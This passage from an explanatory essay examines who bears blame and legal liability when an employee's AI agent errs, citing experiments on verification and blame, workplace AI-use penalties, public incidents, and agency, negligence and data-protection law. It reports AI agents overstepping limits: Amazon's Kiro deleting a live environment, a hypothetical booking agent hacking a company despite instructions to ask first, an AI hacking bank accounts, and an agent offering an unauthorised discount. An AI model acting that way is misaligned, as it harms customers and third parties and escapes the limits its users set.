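| 5% | The same testers after 50 or more prompts, Anthropic | 251 |

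These rates come from other tasks. An account manager looking for one familiar kind of error, such as a forbidden discount, would probably do better than 41%. But every document in Wiles's experiment contained errors, while 99 in 100 of these emails would be fine, and it is hard to keep looking closely for errors that rarely turn up.

At the 41% rate, the manager catches about one error every two days, or one for roughly every twelve hours of reading. That much time is justified for an $8,000 discount but not for a misspelt name, so an employer would want to compare it with the cost of other safeguards.

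### Why a sensible employee might not check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show mathematically that workers can check too little without being biased or tired. In their model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort, *s*, to put into checking the result. More effort makes it likelier that the worker detects an error, but with diminishing returns, while each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. In slightly simplified notation, the worker's net gain from checking is:

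(1 − p) × V × D(s) − C(s)

Here p is the probability that the AI got the task right, and V is the value to the worker of correcting an error, minus the burden of redoing the task. D(s) is the chance of detecting an error with effort s, and C(s) is the burden of that effort. If the burden of even a quick look outweighs its likely benefit, the worker's best choice is not to check at all.

This is another reason reliable agents get less scrutiny. As p approaches 1, the expected gain from checking shrinks towards zero, but checking takes just as much effort. If the account manager's agent made an error in one message in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, each catch would take more than 120 hours of reading, and even a perfectly alert manager would give up.

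V is the value to the worker, but the employer usually has more at stake. An account manager might only have an awkward afternoon over a discount that costs the firm $8,000. Huang and colleagues find that workers who are good at checking become more valuable to their employer when they get AI, while weaker checkers can become less valuable than they were without it. A more capable AI can make this worse, because weak checkers may be tempted to hand over work they previously did better themselves. A small improvement in the AI may be enough to move someone from doing a task by hand to delegating it without checking.

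The records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases show how real data could fit the model. Working alone, the clinician got 45% of the cases completely right. The AI got 37% right, and the clinician with the AI's help got 40%, in about a third less time. According to the model, the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician's records prove very little, but they illustrate a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

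The model also includes the usual argument for holding the named person responsible, which is that a bigger personal loss from failure raises V and so makes checking more worthwhile. But when Huang and colleagues add a time limit, thorough checking can become impossible, however worthwhile it is. An account manager with six hours of messages to read and a full day of other work is in that position, and a harsher penalty would mostly add worry. Huang and colleagues also find that employers can increase checking by rewarding it directly, if they can see it happening.

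### Evidence that thinner review did no visible harm

The best contrary evidence comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company counted *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

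The share of changes later reversed did not rise. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, but the total number of changes roughly tripled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. If human reviewers had been the main defence against serious errors, reversals should have gone up.

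The AI's code may have been good enough to need less review. Software may also have taken over the checking, since automated reviews grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. Or reversals may be too crude a measure. He and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss of quality, because counting reversals and quick bug fixes can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools.

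Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Compared with code in early 2024, human reviewers were by June 2026 writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 46% as many on other changes. They may be commenting less on both because there is so much more code, or because some AI-written code leaves no trace.

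These studies weaken any claim that harm must rise when people check a smaller share of the work, but they are less reassuring about the account manager's emails. The software company used automated reviewers on most of its changes, while nothing stopped the discount before it reached the customer. Developers can also reverse a bad change, often within minutes, but the account manager would have to ask the customer to give up a discount they had already accepted.

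## Whom do people blame, and what happens to the person's reputation?

In several experiments, people blamed a human more for an error when the human had shared the work with an AI than with another person. But this result can change, or even reverse, depending on what people know about the AI's part in the error.

### Taking over from a machine

Elish argued from accident histories that the nearest human takes the blame. Avery tested this idea in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, before ChatGPT came out. Thirty people eligible for jury service in the US each read sixteen reports of crashes involving a car that drove itself until it told the driver to take over. After each report, they rated who was at fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

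The average was 12.5. Avery varied how out of practice the driver was, how hard the situation was and how long before the crash the driver took over. No version averaged above 28, even the harshest, in which an out-of-practice driver took over in something like a torrential rainstorm only moments or minutes before the crash. Another thirty people chose between the driver and the AI's developers, and their average was 12.5. Thirty more chose between the driver and the company that made the AI, and their average was 15.4. Asking about legal liability or blame instead of fault made no significant difference either.

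These groups are small, and some of the blame seems fair, because in some versions the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash. The car study also had no version where one human handed over to another, so it can't show how much of the effect is due to the machine.

Avery's next experiment did compare an AI with a human. In the scenario, an adviser to a court recommended bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant when about $5,000 was more usual, and the judge followed the recommendation. The adviser was an AI for half of the 130 participants and a human expert for the rest. Participants put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI. On a scale where 50 meant equal fault and lower numbers meant the judge was more at fault, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human. This difference is much smaller than the car study suggests, but it is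 better evidence that people treat machines differently.

Avery then ran the AI version again with 80 new participants and told half of them about research showing that such handovers set people up to fail. Those who were told averaged 49.4, close to an even split, while the others averaged 38.3. A boss who understands what checking 120 messages a day involves may therefore judge the account manager less harshly. But Avery deliberately gave one-sided information, and the boss may hear it only from the account manager, who would obviously benefit from it.

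### Sharing the work with an AI

The account manager and the agent work alongside each other all day, with no sudden handover. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 people, on a situation closer to this. A two-member team at a bank made a mistake with loan applications, and participants divided responsibility between the members without learning which one had caused it. In one experiment, participants gave an employee 55 points out of 100 when the other member was a colleague and 64 when it was an AI.

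Severity made little difference. In another experiment, some participants read that the team had falsified clients' finances, and others read that it had put the wrong file numbers on applications, which caused another team to work some overtime. The AI's presence added at least 11 points to the human's share in both cases. An unauthorised discount is probably serious enough to attract the same reaction.

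Researchers disagree about the reason. Avery found that people rated the AI far lower than the judge on moral capacity, and that these ratings correlated with ratings of fault, so perhaps people blame a machine less because they think it can't do wrong in a moral sense. Nyilasy and colleagues tested a similar measure, which included whether the AI could tell right from wrong, and it did not explain their results. Autonomy explained them better. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose what it did, and this accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. If they are right, the effect should weaken as agents visibly make more of their own decisions.

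### Where the AI's share goes

Some people blame the AI, but a court can't make it pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 199 US adults acted as jurors in cases such as an AI deleting business data. They divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company providing it and the AI itself. Among those who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

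You might expect the company providing the AI to pick up the AI's share. But in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of it went to the user or the victim. This count includes people who simply scaled up everybody's share once the AI was gone, so Nguyen and colleagues also compared each new share with a proportional one:

proportional share = original share × 100 ÷ (100 − the AI's share)

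One participant originally assigned 40% of the blame to the company, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. Dividing the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their original shares would have put the company at about 47% and the user at about 41%. Instead, the participant cut the company to 30% and raised the user to 45% and the victim to 25%. Compared with a proportional split, blame moved to the user or the victim in 26 of 95 judgments, and the user took some of it in 16 of those.

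Most people don't single out the user when the AI is left out, though a sizeable minority do. The participants also had no employer to blame. Adding one might have reduced the blame on the user, as happened when other researchers added a careless developer.

### When people blame the AI more

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found the opposite of Avery's result. In their story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI does it by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame and the user's blame separately from 0 to 100, and gave the AI 78 and the user 45. A different group read a version in which the user told the AI to hack the accounts, and gave the user 87 and the AI 47.

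In a later version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have predicted the problem. Participants blamed the user significantly less in this version, though the user had left the AI unsupervised in both. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants also blamed the user less when the AI was described as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. People seem to blame the user less when they can see more of the causes that link the user to the harm.

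The account manager is in some ways closer to this user than to Avery's driver, because the account manager set a goal and the agent chose the means. But robbing a bank is a shocking way to make money, while offering a discount is an ordinary way to win an order, and a careless salesperson might well do it. Carro and Lagnado's participants also knew exactly what the AI had done, whereas the customer and perhaps the boss know only that an email came from the account manager.

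Wiles and colleagues found that some of the blame can also go to the software in companies that list AI agents on the organisation chart. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes this as a way of shifting responsibility.

### How responsible the overseer feels

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A support system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they did.

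Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Having six actions rather than two made no significant difference, so apparently having a choice at all mattered, not the number of options. Everyone could reject the available actions but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, presumably because doing nothing would not save the drone.

The number of options did not change how responsible participants thought the developer was. According to the abstract, it did not change how responsible they thought the AI was either, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups in how they judged the AI. Participants with no real choice may therefore have judged the AI differently.

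An approval prompt resembles the one-option condition, because the agent proposes one email and the account manager can only accept or refuse it. But refusing stops a bad email, so the account manager may feel more responsible than these participants did. With no prompt, as in the example, the account manager doesn't have that choice.

People hold others more responsible for work done with an AI than they hold themselves. In an experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants who imagined working with the AI themselves took 56 points of responsibility, while those who read about someone called Jo in the same position gave Jo 64. The gap was similar when the partner was human, at 45 points against 55, which fits a general tendency to judge others more harshly than ourselves. Working with an AI instead of a human raised both ratings by about 10 points.

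The account manager and the boss could therefore sincerely disagree about blame. The manager remembers having no real chance to stop the email, while the boss sees the manager's name and a sent folder the manager could have opened. Neither study asked an overseer and an observer about the same real error, so it is unknown how much their judgments would differ in an office.

### What colleagues think of people who use AI

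Using AI can harm a person's reputation even when nothing goes wrong. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) cites research by Reif and colleagues (2025) on a "social evaluation penalty", which found that people saw AI users as less competent and less motivated. The article adds that people are told to use AI to be efficient, but risk their colleagues' disapproval when they do.

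Some studies have tried to rule out the possibility that these judgments reflect worse work by AI users. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that Atlassian, a software company, found employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even when the quality of the work was the same. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked 20 real profiles showing how accurate each person had been in an earlier job and how much they had relied on AI. The workers earned more if they predicted later performance well, but they still marked people down for relying on AI, even though they had recently been evaluated in the same way themselves. This need not be prejudice, since a score earned with a lot of AI help may be a weaker sign of the person's own skill.

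The penalty for using AI may depend on who is judging. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether a note said the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or senior engineer. The AI note had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. Almost all the engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves.

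Butler and colleagues set out to test the work of Gai and colleagues, who had found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated AI-assisted engineers 9% less competent. Almost all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. The two results are consistent, and suggest that the account manager has less to fear from colleagues who run their own agents than from a boss or customer who doesn't.

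The Microsoft result has limitations. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they didn't check whether each participant had noticed the note. The note also described AI as an assistant to a human author, and people might react differently to an agent that sends 120 emails a day by itself.

The engineers did rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author had a junior title, and they thought its author less competent. Research that *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reviews likewise suggests that novices suffer more than established professionals when others think they have used AI. A new account manager's reputation may therefore suffer more from the agent's mistake than a senior colleague's would, regardless of who had more control over it.

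### Poor work passed on to others

Reactions are stronger when AI-made work is bad and someone else has to deal with it. In 2025 BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. About 40% said they had received some in the past month, and that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. Around half thought the sender was less capable and less reliable than before, and 42% thought them less trustworthy.

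The recipients were reporting their own impressions, and they may have mistaken some ordinary bad work for AI output. Still, these judgments are easier to defend than a penalty for using AI well. Someone who forwards an unread report saves time by making more work for a colleague. The account manager has similarly made more work for whoever must now sort out the customer's order, but did not choose to send that particular message.

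### To disclose or conceal

Telling people about the agent can make them trust the employee less, even though it seems like the honest solution. In the thirteen experiments Schilke and Reimann ran for *The transparency dilemma*, people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than people who did not. The experiments covered tasks from communication to data analysis and people from supervisors to creative workers. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it, did not remove the penalty, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

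Trust in people fell further when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Freelancers have a particular reason to risk hiding it, because their next job depends on public reviews. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* cites several studies in which workers hid their use of AI.

The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let *d* be the trust a person loses by disclosing, *e* the larger amount they lose if someone exposes them, and *q* the chance of exposure. Leaving honesty aside, concealment costs less on average when:

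q × e < d

If being exposed harms a person's reputation twice as much as disclosing AI use, hiding it does less expected harm as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. The chance might be that low for somebody who uses AI for one report, but an agent sends many more messages, and each could expose its use. Suppose each message has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the agent, independently of the others. At 120 messages a day, the chance that at least one reveals it is 11% after a day and 91% after 20 working days.

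An error also tends to force the employee to disclose the agent. The account manager can't explain the discount truthfully without revealing the agent, so the customer learns about the agent and the mistake at the same time. Disclosing the agent earlier would have lost some trust, but it would have made the later explanation easier to believe.

Schilke and Reimann also argue that people trust a human who discloses AI help less than an AI agent doing the same task alone, because shared authorship leaves it unclear who did what. This is a reason to let the agent write under its own name. However, Butler and colleagues saw no sign of such distrust among the Microsoft engineers, and it may fade as AI use spreads. Butler and colleagues read Schilke and Reimann as predicting that the distrust will last, but the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you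 less* says it is unclear whether it will.

### Four public cases

In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article that quoted a real software developer as saying things an AI tool had made up. The reporter responsible apologised publicly and said they had been working while ill and had not checked the quotations against the source. The article also carried a second reporter's name, but the first said this colleague had no part in the error. Futurism reported that the first reporter lost their job within weeks. The site had a rule against publishing unlabelled AI material, and checking quotations is a basic part of a reporter's work, so this is not a clear case of a moral crumple zone. It does show that a person whose name is on the work won't necessarily be blamed for an error if somebody explains who did what.

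In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. The list was in a supplement the newspaper had bought from a distributor, King Features. A freelancer had used AI to produce the list and not checked the results, and nobody at the newspaper or the distributor caught the invented titles. Readers complained to the newspaper, whose name they knew, but the freelancer lost the work when King Features ended their relationship.

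Deloitte, by contrast, did not publicly name anyone responsible for the errors in a report worth about A$440,000 that its Australian firm wrote for the government's employment department. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the firm agreed to repay part of the fee. A corrected version disclosed that the team had used generative AI, and the department said the recommendations still stood. The firm had sold the report under its own name, so the client had no reason to pursue an individual, though Deloitte may have dealt with its staff privately.

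Amazon's incidents involved agents with access to live systems. In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for cloud customers went down for 13 hours in part of China. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon publicly blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. The company then required peer review for access to live systems.

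Further outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, and in one of them orders across North America fell by 99%. According to an internal memo, best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon began a 90-day safety reset in which two people had to review code changes.

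"User error" sounds like the explanation Elish warned about, since the engineer's permissions were wide enough for the agent to delete a working system. But Amazon also blamed its access controls, named no engineer and changed its procedures, which is better than just telling engineers to be more careful. Requiring a second reviewer makes sense when one bad change can stop orders across a continent.

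## Who is liable to the customer or other outsider who is harmed?

If the customer insists on the 10% discount, the firm will probably have to honour it under ordinary contract law in the US or England. The customer would have little reason to sue the account manager and little chance of winning. The manager faces more legal risk if the agent's email damages someone's reputation or discloses their personal data, because employees generally remain liable for their own wrongs even when the employer is liable too.

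### Why the software is not an "agent" in law

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. That definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of a summary of US common law that judges often follow. Software isn't a person and can't agree in this sense. DeMott explained in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (around 2006) that US law treats a program as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or fax machine.

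An employer may not be responsible for what a human employee does on a *frolic*, the legal term for an errand of the employee's own. DeMott argues that a program that malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, isn't comparable to that employee, so its user can't escape responsibility in the same way.

In the example, the firm is the principal, the account manager is its agent, and the AI agent is a tool. English and Singaporean lawyers who have studied the question also start from the position that an AI system is not a legal person.

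### Does the discount bind the firm?

The account manager had no *actual authority* to offer the discount. In US law, employees have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the employer has told or shown them, that the employer wants them to act as they do. Some of this authority is implied. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document in another city by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has implied authority to spend $150 on a courier, even if the post would have cost $75. A salesperson told to win back customers might likewise have implied authority to offer a small discount, unless the firm forbids it.

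The firm could weaken its own rule by not enforcing it. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, suggests that implied authority might arise where a user has repeatedly let an AI agent perform a type of task without intervening. If the agent had been giving customers 10% off for months and the firm had knowingly accepted the lower payments, the firm would struggle to argue that it had never authorised discounts.

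Customers can't see a firm's internal rules, so US law protects them through *apparent authority*. Someone has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the firm did, that the person can act for the firm. A company email address isn't enough to create it. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a 2006 Massachusetts case that DeMott discusses, a man with no position at Recovery Express used an address at its domain to buy scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The court refused to make Recovery Express pay, reasoning that otherwise even a night watchman with a company address could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

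A person's job is much better evidence of authority. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a 1917 New York case, a record company's agent hired singers for promotional recitals. The company had authorised the agent to offer payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent promised unconditional fees. The court held the company to that promise because the singers had no reason to expect such an unusual restriction.

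An account manager's job normally includes discussing prices, and 10% off an $80,000 order is an ordinary offer. Because the firm gave the manager that job, the customer can probably hold the firm to the $72,000 price. The firm would have a better case if it had told customers that only a director could approve discounts, or if the email had offered 90% off.

US courts had not directly decided how these rules apply to AI agents when the law firm Venable published *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* in April 2026. But the customer in the example relied on a human manager's authority, so a judge would need to make less new law than in a case about a chatbot. English law also recognises apparent authority, and *You're Only Liable Twice*, a 2025 article on AI agents from Technology's Legal Edge, warns that principals can find such authority difficult to disprove.

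A firm can also bind itself afterwards through *ratification*, by knowingly accepting the benefits of an unauthorised act. If the firm reads the email, ships the order and sends an invoice for $72,000, it has probably ratified the discount. Venable warns that leaving an unauthorised act unchallenged can have the same effect, so the firm has to decide quickly whether to object. Some businesses accept the loss. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honoured the wrong prices their AI tools had quoted to customers.

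The firm might instead argue that the offer was a mistake, which generally helps only if the customer knew or should have known of the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes how the country's highest court split over whether the trades should stand. The majority considered what the programmer of the winning side's software knew when writing it, found no knowledge of the mistake and upheld the trades. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader could have thought the prices were genuine.

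The firm would probably lose under either approach, since a customer who sees 10% off has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the customer had also used an AI agent to accept the offer, the majority's approach would be hard to apply, because no programmer decides in advance which offers such an agent will accept.

### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is about a chatbot on the airline's website. A passenger booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral relied on the chatbot's statement that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.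 It awarded C$650.88 in damages, as Thompson reported in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024).

The award was for *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it, so the passenger didn't have to prove that Air Canada had agreed to the lower fare. If the discount turned out not to bind the firm, the account manager's customer could try the same claim, for instance if they had rejected a rival's offer because of the email.

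*Moffatt* has limited weight, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In 1972, for example, a US federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake.

A Chinese court has since ruled for the company, though on very different facts. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang challenged this with evidence, the system promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI can't make legally binding statements of intent by itself, and that the developer had not authorised it to make them on the company's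 behalf. Song and Wang report that the developer had also taken reasonable care by using common accuracy measures and warning users about errors. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

Liang was using a general information tool, and few people would expect its developer to pay any compensation offered in its output. The account manager's customer, however, received a price from the person who handles the account, with no warning that AI was involved.

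### When the firm pays for an employee's wrong

Some claims don't depend on a contract. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In the US this covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer. Connecting a private AI agent to a work mailbox to win more orders is probably covered, because the employee is trying to help the employer.

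In a July 2026 legal statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group whose earlier statements courts have often cited, rejected the idea that English courts might treat an AI agent like an employee and make the business using it vicariously liable for its actions. Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that vicarious liability requires another legal person who has committed a wrong, and an AI isn't a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully. Technology's Legal Edge had suggested in 2025 that courts might treat AI agents like employees. The Taskforce's statement doesn't bind courts, and very few cases on AI liability have reached them.

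This rule is unfortunate for the named person, because a claimant who relies on vicarious liability has to prove that an employee did something wrong, and the person whose name is on the email is the obvious candidate. The claimant's lawyers may spend much of the case arguing that the account manager was careless, even if they expect only the firm to pay. The law can therefore reinforce Elish's moral crumple zone without making the manager pay.

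A claimant can avoid this by arguing that the firm itself was negligent, for example by letting an agent send 120 messages a day with no check on their content. Some duties also stay with an organisation whoever or whatever does the work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) mentions a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. In England, an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm caused by AI even if it wasn't careless in allowing the AI's use.

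### Could the customer sue the account manager?

Vicarious liability allows the claimant to sue the employer as well as the employee. In the US, employees are liable for their own *torts*, civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, even when they commit them for an employer. Business Law Today gives the example of an employee who causes a car accident while driving for work and is personally liable to the injured person.

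A dispute over a discount is different, because under US law an employee who negotiates openly on an employer's behalf isn't normally a party to the contract with the customer. Many US states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses under the *economic loss rule*, on the theory that the parties could have dealt with the risk in their contract. The rule varies between states and has exceptions, including for professional services, fraud and some misrepresentations.

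A manager who never saw the email can hardly have lied to its recipient. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the taskforce's view that, in England, people are liable in deceit for an AI's statement only if they knew enough about what it would state and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true.

Under the US rules, a person who makes a contract for an employer also implicitly promises the customer that they have the power to bind that employer. The account manager is probably safe from a claim based on this promise, because the job gives the manager apparent authority over prices. A colleague from another department whom the software had selected as the "fallback sender" would be less safe. The firm could argue that nobody would expect this person to set prices, and the customer could then sue the colleague for promising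 an authority they didn't have. The colleague would reply that they had made no offer, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that when the offer came from their mailbox.

Whether the firm could make the manager repay the $8,000 is a separate matter of employment law.

### Could the firm recover from the builder?

In England, the taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies that supply and use AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists the terms that matter as warranties (promises about the product), indemnities, and clauses that limit or exclude liability. US firms negotiate much the same terms with their suppliers.

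The firm would first need to show that the builder had broken one of its promises. That would be difficult if the firm had never given the agent its discount rules, especially since builders' terms for business customers commonly make those customers responsible for evaluating outputs. Frankfurt Kurnit also expects suppliers to require human oversight in their contracts. A firm that had agreed to this and then let the agent send emails without review might have no claim.

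Even with a good claim, the firm may recover little, because software suppliers often limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year. If the firm pays $100 a month for the agent and has agreed to such a limit, it could recover at most $1,200 of its $8,000 loss, and that amount might not cover its legal costs.

Members of the legal working group behind IMDA's paper worried that every company in the chain would use disclaimers to pass the risk on until it reached the end user. Singapore and some other countries restrict unfair disclaimers, but these laws usually give business customers less protection than consumers.

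The account manager's customer has no contract with the builder and can't normally rely on the firm's contract with it. The English taskforce thinks developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable in negligence, but developers of general-purpose models mostly won't be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A company selling a specialised sales agent may therefore be more likely to be liable than the company that developed the agent's underlying model. But English negligence law, like US law, restricts claims for purely financial loss, so this distinction may not help a customer whose only loss is the discount.

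Suppliers can also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't establish that Workday had discriminated, and it wouldn't help a firm that regrets a discount its AI agent offered.

### The EU's new product liability rules

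*Strict liability* for defective products lets an injured person claim without proving that anyone was careless. In England it probably doesn't cover software that isn't built into a physical product, though the Law Commission plans to review this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

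The directive won't help the account manager's customer, a business that lost a discount, because it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury and certain damage to property or data. Harm to reputation or loss of privacy alone doesn't qualify.

Claims under the directive are mainly against manufacturers, so an employee who uses an AI agent at work would not normally be the defendant. An employer that also sells AI products has more reason to be careful. SBAM's *If Your AI Goes Rogue, Must You Pay for the Damages?* (2026) points out that a company can count as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a system or puts its own name on it. The EU has dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI user's fault had caused harm.

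### Can a defendant blame the agent?

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, passed as AB 316, has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. The word "used" seems broad enough to cover the account manager as well as the firm.

AB 316 doesn't make every user liable. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill sets out the usual test for negligence, under which the claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach and resulting harm. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The account manager couldn't defend a negligence claim just by arguing that the agent had acted on its own, but could show that the boss had chosen automatic sending and allowed no time for checks.

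### If the email is defamatory

Suppose the agent had falsely told the customer that a rival supplier was under investigation for fraud. The rival has no contract with the firm, so it would sue for defamation. In the US, an employee who publishes a defamatory statement at work can be personally liable alongside the employer. It is less clear whether an account manager has published a message they never saw.

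The English taskforce would ask whether the manager "participated in, or authorised" the publication. It thinks people are more likely to count as publishers if they review an AI's output before it goes out, or deliberately use AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. An account manager who approved the email in a queue of 120 would therefore be more exposed on this point than one whose agent sent it without approval, even if the manager who approved it was tired and gave it little thought.

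Turning off review doesn't reliably protect the manager, who might still have authorised the agent's emails in general. Whittaker notes that several common defences aren't available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed. The rival would also have to prove serious harm under England's Defamation Act 2013, which for a business means serious financial loss. One email to one customer might not cause such a loss, but the same accusation in 120 emails could.

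### If the email discloses personal data

The agent might instead have attached another client's file, including the home addresses and bank details of that client's employees. Under UK and EU data protection law, the people affected would normally seek compensation from the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. An employee who follows the organisation's instructions isn't usually a controller, but can become one by taking the data for their own purposes. In the UK, knowingly or recklessly disclosing personal data without the controller's consent can also be a crime. An employee who gives an unapproved private agent access to client files is therefore in a weaker position than someone using an agent the employer supplied.

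The employer doesn't always share the liability. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had leaked colleagues' payroll data because of a grudge. An account manager who uses an agent carelessly while trying to sell is doing the employer's business, so the employer would probably still be liable.

IMDA's working group considered a harder case in which a private user, Alice, tells her agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. She then asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The online document containing her details is temporarily unavailable, so the agent hacks the company that stores it. The hack exposes other people's data, and some of them become victims of identity theft.

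The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and questioned whether she should have to monitor the agent constantly. It also recognised that everybody involved might have taken reasonable care, which would leave the victims without a negligence claim. Some members saw advantages in strict liability, perhaps with one company paying the victims first and then recovering money from the others. Other members feared that strict liability would make users less careful.

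Alice could argue that nobody expects a booking assistant to hack a company. The account manager would find it harder to argue that nobody expects a misdirected file. In Singapore, negligence law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Anyone who lets software send emails from a mailbox full of client files can foresee that it might send a file to the wrong person.

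### Why claimants usually pursue the employer

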